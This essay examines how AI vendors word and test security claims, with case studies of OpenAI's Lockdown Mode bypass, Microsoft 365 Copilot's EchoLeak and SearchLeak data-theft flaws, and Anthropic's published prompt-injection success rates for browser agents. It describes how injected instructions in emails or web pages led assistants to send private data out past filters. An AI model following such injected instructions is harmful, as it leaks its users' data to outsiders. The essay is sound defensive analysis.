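# How security guarantees for LLM products are stated, tested and broken

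## What a security claim about an AI product says

A security claim about an AI product is a public statement that the product resists some kind of attack, misuse or data leak. Companies and open-source projects that build on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make these claims on product pages, in help articles and in research papers. Customers rely on them when deciding whether to connect a chatbot to a company mailbox, for example, but few can check them. The wording is therefore important, since it determines what observation, if any, would count against the claim.

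In February 2026 OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) makes claims that vary widely in quality. OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables certain tools and capabilities" that an attacker could use to get data out of a conversation, and that when ChatGPT browses the web in this mode, "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". It also says that ChatGPT's business plans "already provide enterprise-grade data security".

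"Enterprise-grade" is the emptiest of these phrases. It has no unit or threshold and specifies no attacker or loss, so nobody could design a test that the business plans would fail. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a paper on how engineers argue that software is dependable, defines a claim as a statement that people can evaluate for truth and back with objective evidence. By that definition, the phrase is hardly a claim. The sentence about browsing is far better because an engineer watching the traffic could disprove it by finding a single outgoing live request. It covers only browsing, though, and data can leave a chat by other routes. "Deterministically" means that ordinary software switches the tools off whatever the model writes, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI chose the right tools to switch off.

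OpenAI's help article *Lockdown Mode* gives some of the details that the announcement leaves out. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In company workspaces, it does not automatically turn off connected apps, so administrators have to review those themselves. OpenAI also "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", meaning the unauthorized removal of data.

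### How an LLM product is put together

The model at the centre of such a product continues text by computing which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, given all the text so far, then appending that token and repeating the process. The developer builds the rest of the product around the model. Tools are software functions that the model can trigger by writing a request in an agreed format, for example to search the web, send an email or run code. An LLM system that acts through tools is called an agent. The model also receives private data from the user's files, mailbox and earlier chats. Guardrails are components that inspect or block the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Many are classifiers, smaller models that label text as allowed or not allowed, while others are plain rules in code, such as a ban on sending mail to outside addresses.

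Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's emails. The product joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one prompt, perhaps runs a classifier over it, and passes it to the model. If the model's output contains a tool request, the surrounding software carries it out. Anyone can write part of the prompt by sending the user an email.

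Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in content that the system will process, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. This happened in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Programmers dealt with a similar, older problem, SQL injection, by keeping instructions and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why that remedy does not carry over to prompt injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, for example, a web form, and a carelessly written website runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this wherever programmers use them, because they send the user's text to the database separately from the command, and the database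 never treats that text as a command.

An LLM has no such slot. Developers can mark the emails as data, or train the model to give more weight to instructions from the proper source, and both make attacks harder. But the marks, the instructions and the emails still reach the model as one sequence of tokens. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix, and advises builders to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. On that view, ordinary code that limits what the system can do is a more valuable safeguard than a filter meant to keep bad text away from the model.

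Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about LLM security, complained in a post that people kept confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, a user attacks the provider's rules by getting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block, and any harm falls mostly on third parties. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker is an outsider who may never have used the product. (Willison's own definition is a little wider and includes users who attack a developer's instructions. David C calls attacks by outsiders indirect prompt injection.) A company's claim about jailbreaks can therefore be true and impressive but of no use to a customer who needs to protect a mailbox.

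The danger for that customer is a combination that Willison (2026) calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Lockdown Mode, which Willison welcomed, restricts the third but does not stop the injection itself. OpenAI gives the example of an instruction hidden in an uploaded file, which could still lead ChatGPT to a wrong answer even if no data escaped.

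### Five kinds of claim

Security claims about AI products come in five kinds: absolute, structural, process, effort and rate. They differ in what could support them and in what could refute them, and the second difference is more useful to a sceptical reader.

An absolute claim is a claim that some bad event does not or cannot happen, usually worded with "prevents" or "stops". VPN Central's *ChatGPT flaw allowed silent data exfiltration from chats* cites an example from OpenAI's help documentation, which stated that the environment where ChatGPT runs code for data analysis cannot generate direct outbound network requests. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, found a hidden channel out of that environment that could carry a user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI has since closed it. One working attack is enough to refute an absolute claim, and no number of failed attacks can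 prove it. Check Point's attack may not have refuted this one, because a hidden channel is arguably not "direct", but most users would not have read the sentence that closely. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for makers who can explain how they reduce it.

A structural claim is that a bad event cannot happen because the surrounding software does not permit it, whatever the model outputs. One example is Lockdown Mode, which disables certain tools. Evidence for a structural claim comes from inspecting the code, settings and network traffic, and for a few designs, such as the agent system CaMeL, from mathematical proof. The claim is false if the software permits even one path to the bad event. Check Point found such a path in Lockdown Mode too. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to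 Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), a weakness in ChatGPT's web page preview feature let content escape the mode's restrictions and carry chat data out. OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026.

The finding contradicted none of OpenAI's sentences, even though the mode had failed at the one job OpenAI built it for. The sentence about browsing was still true because the data did not leave through browsing. The sentence about disabling "certain" tools was also still true. OpenAI's help article lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the remaining risks, and the flaw fits that description fairly well.

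Process claims are about the company's conduct. An example from OpenAI's help article is "We are continually working to harden our multi-layered security and safety systems". Claims that a product is "audited" or "certified" are stronger, because an outsider has checked. Auditors need a standard to check against, and the European standards body ETSI has published one for AI, a set of baseline cyber security requirements to which David C ties the advice above. Audit reports with a stated scope and date can support a process claim. Refuting one requires showing that the work did not take place or that the certificate covers a different product. A successful attack is not enough, because a certificate can remain accurate even if attackers steal the system's data the day after the inspection. A process claim is weaker still when the company assesses itself. OpenAI attaches an "Elevated Risk"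 label to some features and will remove it "once we determine that security advances have sufficiently mitigated those risks", but it gives no threshold.

An effort claim reports how long people tried to break a system without success. Anthropic has made one about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of blocked requests. An example from outside AI is CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) whose developers had proved much of it correct. *The HACMS program* recounts that the programming-language researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. After about six years of processor time, his tool had found no case in which CompCert's verified middle section produced wrong code. The bugs that did turn up in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of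 the hardware.

With some assumptions, effort can be expressed in numbers. A 1996 *Conference Report* describes an experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden had students try to break into a computer system. The times of the breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. If that is right, the chance that the system holds out for *t* hours is e^(−t/4), or about 14% for an eight-hour working day. By the same formula, if testers work for 300 hours and find nothing, the true mean could still be as low as 100 hours at the usual 95% confidence. That bound applies only to attackers with the same skill, access and motivation as the testers. A later break would not make "no break found in 300 hours" false, but one that took little time and few resources would refute the inference readers draw from it, that breaking the product takes a great deal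 of work.

That leaves rates, such as "blocks 99% of attacks". They look like the most scientific kind and need the most unpacking.

### What an attack rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in a test that reach their goal. A product that "blocks 97%" has an attack success rate of 3% on a particular collection of attacks. In a static test, that collection is a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, someone designs or adjusts the attack to get past the particular defence, as a real attacker with time and a motive would.

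The same product can yield very different security figures, as an invented example shows. A tester runs 200 recorded attacks against an email assistant and 6 succeed, a rate of 3%. But 160 of the attacks are rewordings of one famous attack, which the guardrail detects every time. All 6 successes come from the other 40, where the rate is 15%. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts using only attacks like those 40, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. An attacker who studied each failure before trying again would presumably do better.

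Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warned that when red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by trying to break it, turns up many successful attacks, they may all be the same attack repeated. Zorz also reported that training agents on more prompt injections had left them easier to hijack. Test results also depend on how the attacks are worded. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, in a 2026 study that Willison discusses, found that models partly judge who is speaking from the style of a text. When the researchers reworded their attacks to change the style but keep the meaning the same to a human reader, success fell from 61% to 10% on average. A company that had tested only the reworded attacks could have published the 10% figure in good faith. The researchers described their result as holding "in our dataset", and product pages would do well to include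 a similar qualification.

A rate claim is supported by a test that others can repeat, which means publishing the list of attacks or at least describing what kinds it contains. A repeat that gives a markedly different rate refutes the claim, but a single successful attack doesn't, because a claimed rate of 3% already allows for some.

Security tests of LLM products are hard to repeat. Attacks on image classifiers followed simple rules. The attacker could change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, and succeeded if the label came out wrong. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can write anything to an LLM, and that success means "harmful" output, which somebody has to judge. Testers often use another LLM as the judge. Some of these judges count every answer short of a refusal as a success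 for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. A good attack may also fool the judge along with the product. A guardrail built on the same model as the judge will score perfectly even if it works badly, and a product that refuses every request will score perfectly too. Companies also update their systems without announcement, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists a few months later.

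Security claims also change. OpenAI stated in an FAQ, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". OpenAI's help article now describes it as "a known security risk when an AI system processes untrusted content".

Rando and colleagues also record the opposite view. Some researchers think the messiness comes from working on real problems instead of toy ones, and that several imperfect layers may give enough protection in practice. Whether they do depends on how much harm a successful attack does and how many times an attacker can try. Stopping all but three attacks in a hundred is a fine result if the attacks are only a nuisance, but a poor one if each success exposes the contents of a customer's mailbox and the attacker can retry freely.

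All of this assumes a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. Security claims often lack one, in AI and in other fields. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 24 security claims about encryption schemes that take their keys from biology. None had full support, and one recurring reason was the lack of a defined attacker.

### Herley's argument, and the reply to it

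A break shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, however the claim is worded. Cormac Herley of Microsoft explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), using the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. If thieves empty an account, its password was not in that set. If nothing happens for years, the password may be in the set, or thieves might still empty the account tomorrow.

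The claim that some measure *X* is necessary for security means that every system in *Y* has *X*. Refuting it would require identifying a member of *Y* that lacks *X*, and nobody can identify members of *Y*, so the claim cannot be refuted for any *X*. For example, Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer. The claim that *X* is sufficient means that every system with *X* is in *Y*, and one break of a system that has *X* refutes it.

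Weakening the claim that a measure is "necessary" to the claim that it "improves security" does little to make it testable. Even if customers with and without the measure fare equally well, its defenders can answer that it is a second line of defence that has not yet been needed. Mathematical proof does not solve the problem either, because a proof depends on assumptions about the attacker. If a proof assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will show that the assumption is wrong, but no observation can disprove an assumption that they can do something, such as get hold of the file of scrambled passwords.

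Claims that a security measure is necessary make defences pile up, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no experience can justify removing one. Nor can anyone rank the measures by importance. Herley's example is the advice to use a different random password for every account. A user with a hundred accounts and moderately strong passwords would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of π. For AI products, the argument applies most strongly to the sales pitch that no company should run an agent without a certain guardrail. If a company does without it for a year and comes to no harm, that doesn't refute the pitch. The claim that the guardrail prevents prompt injection is bolder and, from a tester's point of view, better, because one successful injection refutes it.

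Herley also argues that an unfalsifiable claim becomes falsifiable once its maker states the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. The conditions have to be firm, such as a named attacker, a named loss and a named period. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because after any failed attack one can reply that the attacker lacked motivation.

Suppose OpenAI had claimed that, during 2026, an attacker using only a shared chat could not get any of a user's messages sent to an outside server while Lockdown Mode was on. Check Point's finding would have refuted that claim, because a shared chat was one of the ways to carry out the attack. If the claim had covered only attackers who plant text on web pages, the finding, as The Hacker News describes it, would not have refuted it. Both claims are testable, but they give a customer very different amounts of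 protection.

The bounds that make a claim refutable are also the weak point of this reply, because they leave things out and real attackers don't have to stay inside them. Herley makes the same point about security goals in general. Engineers can check whether a system meets them, but someone may still do the damage in a way the model doesn't cover. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), a philosophical treatment of the problem, accepts this as normal. It draws on Karl Popper's and Imre Lakatos's philosophy of science and mathematics, in which theories and even theorems improve through counterexamples, and proposes that security claims should improve in the same way. This requires claims specific enough for a counterexample to refute, and a phrase like "enterprise-grade" is too vague for that.

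## Microsoft 365 Copilot: layered filters and the EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. When an employee asks it a question, it uses retrieval-augmented generation: it searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and has an LLM write the answer. Copilot therefore has two parts of the lethal trifecta by design, private data and text from strangers, so its security depends heavily on blocking the third, a way to send data out.

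### What Microsoft promised

In July 2024, Microsoft promised on its privacy page, *Data, Privacy, and Security for Microsoft Copilot for Microsoft 365*, that Copilot "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions". It also promised that prompts, retrieved data and answers "remain within the Microsoft 365 service boundary", and listed "blocking prompt injections (jailbreak attacks)" among the product's protections.

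The permission promise is structural and the strongest of the three. Copilot uses the same access controls as the rest of Microsoft 365, so an employee who cannot open a salary spreadsheet should not be able to get its contents through Copilot. But the promise covers only what Copilot may read for a user, not where the data goes next. "Blocking prompt injections" sounds absolute, but in the brackets Microsoft equates prompt injection with jailbreaking, the confusion Willison complained about. In an FAQ on the same page, Microsoft describes only attacks by users and makes the softer claim that Copilot "is designed to protect against prompt injection attacks". A customer worried about hostile emails could not tell whether Microsoft was promising anything about them.

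Microsoft's April 2024 blog post *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* described an email that would make an AI system search the user's mailbox for sensitive messages and leak them by loading an image from the attacker's server. EchoLeak worked in much the same way. The post also presented a defence called Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Microsoft reported that Spotlighting cut the success rate of such attacks from more than 20% "to below the threshold of detection", but the post did not describe the attacks used to measure this.

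That December, Ho quoted the product manager Ken Archer in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, a feature on Microsoft's website. Archer conceded that LLMs cannot distinguish a user's instructions from the data they are working on, but concluded that businesses could build AI applications "with confidence by closing off these attack vectors".

The fullest description of Copilot's protections is on an undated security page whose text probably predates EchoLeak. There Microsoft claims a "robust defense-in-depth strategy", which means stacking several safeguards so that the failure of one is not fatal. Copilot's safeguards included classifiers for injected instructions, a requirement that a person approve actions such as sending an email, and the removal of "unnecessary data egress mechanisms", meaning routes by which data could leave. Microsoft had also hired an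 outside company, Casaba Security, to test nine Copilot implementations, and it offered customers a third-party vulnerability assessment to download. Microsoft adds that an attacker who gets through can reach only what the user can reach. That limit offers much less protection when the user has access to sensitive data, as a finance director would, than when the user is an intern.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that it named EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. An outsider could use a single email to make Copilot send out private data from the material it was working with. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot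 ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists Outlook, OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams as possible sources of that data. The victim did not have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led its search to retrieve the attacker's email.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, identify the protections that failed:

- **The injection classifier.** Microsoft had trained it to recognise text that looks like an attack on an AI system. The email did not look like one.
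- **Link redaction.** Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, and treated images in a similar way. The filter covered the usual ways of writing a link or an image but missed an equivalent one.
- **The content security policy.** This is a list, enforced by the browser, of the sites from which a page may load content. Microsoft's list was broad, and one of its own services on the list would pass requests on to sites that were not.

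The usual argument for layers assumes that they fail independently. If three filters each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, then one attack in a thousand gets past all three. That estimate holds for an attacker who tries things at random, but someone who studies the filters can build one attack that gets past them all. Two of Copilot's three layers were fixed rules, so an attack that got past them once would get past them every time. The layers also depended on each other, because link redaction and the content security policy both acted on the model's output, which the attacker could influence once the classifier had let the email through.

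*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, presents the attack as a new technique, "LLM Scope Violation", in which outside text leads a model to use private data. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, was not persuaded that the technique needed a name. Willison had seen the same kind of theft in a dozen products and blamed models' familiar inability to take account of where their tokens came from. If Willison is right, better filters would have closed these particular gaps but left the underlying weakness in place. Reddy and Gujral recommend better filters, but also access rules based on where text came from, which would not depend on recognising an attack.

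Some of Microsoft's 2024 promises held up better than others against EchoLeak. The permission promise held throughout, because Copilot retrieved only data the victim was entitled to see, even though it then sent that data to an attacker. The data would have left the "service boundary", although Microsoft could fairly reply that its statement about the boundary described how it processes data and was not about attackers. The claim of "blocking prompt injections" was false in the ordinary sense of the words.

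Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. No public evidence contradicts this. Because Microsoft runs the servers, it is in the best position to know, but its statement is hard for anyone else to check. Any victims would have been little help, since the attack gave them no sign of it.

### What a CVE entry and a severity score record

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number so that people know which one is meant. Microsoft assigns the numbers for flaws in its own products and writes the entries. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, reproduces the EchoLeak entry, which describes the flaw in one sentence as an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network". The entry also gives a category, a date and a tag for services that run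 only on the vendor's servers, but it has a dash in place of the affected version.

The entry does not cover which protections failed, how long the flaw had existed, how many customers it exposed or how Microsoft looked for abuse. The format suits software that customers install themselves, since they can check the version number to see whether they need to update. Copilot's customers have no version to check and can only rely on Microsoft's statement that the fix is in place.

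The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack works over a network, is not complicated, and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim, which gives an exploitability figure of 3.9. NVD put the impact at 3.6 and added the two to get 7.5. Microsoft put the impact at 4.7, partly because it judged that the attacker could also make limited changes to data. It also judged that the damage had spread from the flawed component to something under separate control, which CVSS calls a change of scope. A change of scope raises the impact figure and multiplies the total by 1.08, and (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 rounds up to 9.3. If NVD had agreed with Microsoft only about scope, its score would have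 been 8.6.

More than half of the gap therefore comes from whether Copilot and the user's mailbox count as one system or two. Reasonable people can disagree about this, but a customer comparing 9.3 with 7.5 would be unlikely to guess that it explains most of the difference.

A CVSS score measures how severe a flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, GCVE listed that chance as about 7% for EchoLeak, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak on its own servers eighteen months earlier, so attackers should no longer have been able to exploit it.

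### SearchLeak and the confidential emails

In June 2026, researchers at Varonis Threat Labs disclosed another way to steal data through Copilot, which they called SearchLeak. It is a separate flaw from EchoLeak, with its own number, CVE-2026-42824, though some websites treat the two as one. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) places it in Copilot's Enterprise Search. Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, and that one click could expose emails, calendar details and files. Anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a real microsoft.com address.

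SearchLeak also combined several weaknesses. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* lists a prompt injection, a timing flaw in the handling of web content, and a flaw in Bing that let an attacker use Microsoft's server to send requests. As in EchoLeak, the data left through a trusted Microsoft service. By March 2026, Microsoft had also warned about similar links. In a discussion of attacks on the memory of AI assistants, it called links that carry a ready-made prompt "a practical 1-click attack vector".

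The severity ratings were confusing again. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical under its own system but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while NVD gave it 7.5. A disagreement about how to score the victim's click would be enough to explain the difference. Under the CVSS formula, NVD's 7.5 for EchoLeak would have been 6.5 if that attack had required a click. TechRadar reported a rating of "10/10" and urged readers to "patch now", although Microsoft had made the fix on its own servers and customers had nothing to patch.

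Another failure that year involved no attacker. Companies can put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on emails and files, then set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from using items with that label. Microsoft had stated in July 2025 documentation that Copilot "honors your security & data protection controls". On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite such a policy. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the service notice in which Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

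Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft said nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see. That was probably true, since people may read their own sent emails. But Microsoft was defending its promise about permissions, when the promise it had broken was about labels. A company uses a DLP policy of this kind to keep certain material away from Copilot even when the employee may read it.

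Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's notice, which described the emails as "being incorrectly processed". Microsoft did not defend the behaviour by citing its documentation, which Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes. According to that documentation, labelled content that Copilot ignores in certain Office apps "remains available" to it elsewhere, including in Copilot Chat.

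The label promise has an advantage over "defence in depth" because customers can test it. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential, and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. If Copilot had summarised the message even once, that would have shown that the policy was not working. Customers were the first to report the January failure, and Office 365 for IT Pros wondered why Microsoft's testing had not covered a folder as obvious as Sent Items.

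### How the wording changed

A month after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The company said it designs its systems so that an injection can succeed without harming customers, and that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". The post separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft counts injection classifiers as probabilistic and acknowledges that detecting every injection is an open research problem. This position differs greatly from "blocking prompt injections" and is a more honest account of what filters can do.

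Microsoft's new wording, "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods", has its own weakness because it excludes methods that researchers have yet to find. EchoLeak had bypassed similar fixed rules by using a variant they did not cover. In the post, which does not mention EchoLeak, Microsoft also says it responds to each report by looking for variants across "the general class of issues". SearchLeak, eleven months later, suggests that the search missed something, though the two flaws differ enough that Microsoft could dispute this.

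Other pages became only a little more precise. In July 2025, Microsoft was still telling business customers "You're protected against AI security and copyright risks", followed by the weaker "We help safeguard against AI-focused risks". By November 2025, it had added a statement to its security page that Copilot ignores junk mail and untrusted Teams chats, such as those from outside contacts. Microsoft Japan quotes this statement in *MicrosoftのAIサービスにおけるセキュリティ対策*, a slide deck on security measures in Microsoft's AI services. The new statement is an improvement because a customer can check it by sending a chat from an outside account. Microsoft Japan also warns in the slides that defending against one attack at a time is always too late and leaves gaps for attackers to target, which fairly describes what happened with EchoLeak.

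Microsoft's later article *AI Application Security Series 1* describes EchoLeak in milder terms than the company's own rating did. It calls EchoLeak a technique that could extract "limited data" under certain conditions, and says such cases are instructive "not because the tools 'failed' in a conventional sense". The data was limited to what the victim could see. But in the CVE entry, Microsoft had rated the loss of confidentiality as high, the top of the scale, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had rated the technical impact as "total".

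The most useful changes were to the product and came in 2026. From July, a new filter in Defender, Microsoft's email security service, looks for injected instructions and quarantines the emails it flags with the highest confidence (Microsoft, 2026). The filter is on by default on certain plans. It is another classifier, so an attacker can study it as Aim Labs studied the last one. Microsoft also introduced an optional DLP control that stops Copilot from processing email from outside or untrusted domains. Microsoft says that when an administrator turns it on, Copilot will not summarise such emails, refer to them or base its answers on them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) connects the control to the route that EchoLeak used. Because the control keeps every outside email away from Copilot, it does not depend on recognising an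 attack.

### Whether the layers worked

Microsoft can defend its layered approach by pointing out that researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak and reported it privately, that it fixed the flaw for every customer at once, and that there are no known victims. The layers also made the attack more work, since Aim Labs had to find a gap in each. Microsoft compares its approach to the protections in ordinary software that make programming errors harder to exploit. Engineers value those protections even though they don't expect them to work every time.

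That is decent evidence that Microsoft responds to reports and fixes the flaws they reveal. It is much weaker evidence for the filters, none of which stopped the attack. The fix also took about four months, during which customers were unknowingly exposed to a working attack. Microsoft's process also depends on outsiders who are willing to look for flaws. In Ho's article, Archer had said that Microsoft keeps up with threats "by inviting people to attack us". Yet a researcher who reported another data leak in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in September 2025, got no reward because Copilot was outside the scope of the bug bounty, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Exfiltrate Sensitive Data*.

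The objection to "defence in depth" is that no event could have shown it to be false, because the phrase never specified which attacks the layers would stop or how often. Microsoft went on using it without contradiction after EchoLeak got past every layer in its way. Microsoft's best answer is the third-party assessment, which lets customers read what outside testers examined, though the assessment goes out of date as Copilot changes.

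Microsoft could have made a narrower claim, such as that Copilot's answers never cause a browser to contact a server outside a published list. EchoLeak would have disproved that claim, and a customer's own engineers might have disproved it earlier. Administrators can already run this kind of test on the block on outside email. An administrator can turn the block on, send in a harmless email about an invented project from an outside account, and ask Copilot about the project. If Copilot's answer includes any details from the email, the control has failed. With the block on, Copilot can't summarise an email from a client, which is presumably why Microsoft leaves the choice to administrators.

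## AI agents in the browser: protection stated as a percentage

Administrators can stop Copilot from reading email sent by strangers, but they can't protect a browser agent the same way, because it has to read strangers' web pages. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension for the Chrome browser, is one such agent. It reads pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons for the user, often on sites where the user is already logged in. Anthropic warns that any page, advertisement, embedded document or script could carry an injected instruction, and that the many actions a browser agent can take give attackers many ways to exploit it.

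Anthropic publishes success rates for these attacks rather than promising that its agents stop them. The rates for agents with safeguards fell from about 11% in May 2025 to zero in September 2026. The agents have almost certainly become harder to hijack, but the figures don't show how much harder, because nearly every one comes from a different test.

### From 11% to zero

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on how it tested the model. One test used around 600 scenarios containing attacks, such as pop-ups or hidden text, meant to divert the agent from the user's task. The scenarios covered coding platforms, web browsers and email. The model resisted 71% of the attacks without safeguards and 89% with them. The safeguards included detectors that could halt the model in the middle of a task. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did slightly better without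 safeguards, resisting 74%.

In August 2025 Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome as a preview for invited users. In the announcement, it reported an attack success rate of 23.6% without safeguards and 11.2% with them, over 123 test cases. May's result, in which 11% of attacks got past the safeguards, came from a different test, and its similarity to the 11.2% figure is a coincidence.

Anthropic changed the test again that November, when it opened the extension to more users with its Claude Opus 4.5 model. The new test used an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Anthropic ran the same attacker against both the August safeguards and the new ones, so the comparison between them was fair. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives the new rate as 1% and says this is still a meaningful risk.

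By July 2026, the reported attack success rate for browser agents had reached zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked against Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results for 110 browser environments with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded. None succeeded in "auto mode", which combines two safeguards. Prompt injection probes check what the agent has just read for anything resembling an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions.

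| Date and product | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | About 600 computer-use scenarios | 29% without safeguards, 11% with them |
| August 2025, Claude for Chrome | 123 test cases | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025, Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker combining known techniques | About 1% with new safeguards |
| July 2026, Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
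| September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 browser environments, ten attempts at each | 2.64% without safeguards, 0% in auto mode |

The zero for Fable 5.1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then reused them on the newer ones without adjusting them to get past auto mode. The browser test therefore relies largely on a fixed set of known attacks, and Anthropic warns in the same system card that such sets "can provide a false sense of security".

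The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. That model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, though Anthropic warned that it was in some cases more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Fable 5.1 had been out for ten weeks when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the successor's system card has its own section on prompt injection.

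### How much depends on the test

A benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan shows how much a score can change when the test changes. The benchmark grew out of public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Gray Swan selects competition attacks that worked against several models and runs them against new models.

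In July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on this benchmark. In September the figure was 4.8%. The increase doesn't mean the model had become easier to attack, because the test conditions had changed. Anthropic's September results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to leave its misuse classifiers on, and these hand some requests to an older model.

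A stronger attacker can matter even more. Gray Swan also makes Shade, a program that learns to attack agents by trial and error. Anthropic used it to attack coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With the probes running, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model in the same scenarios, it succeeded in 12.80% of attempts with the probes running and 56.87% without them.

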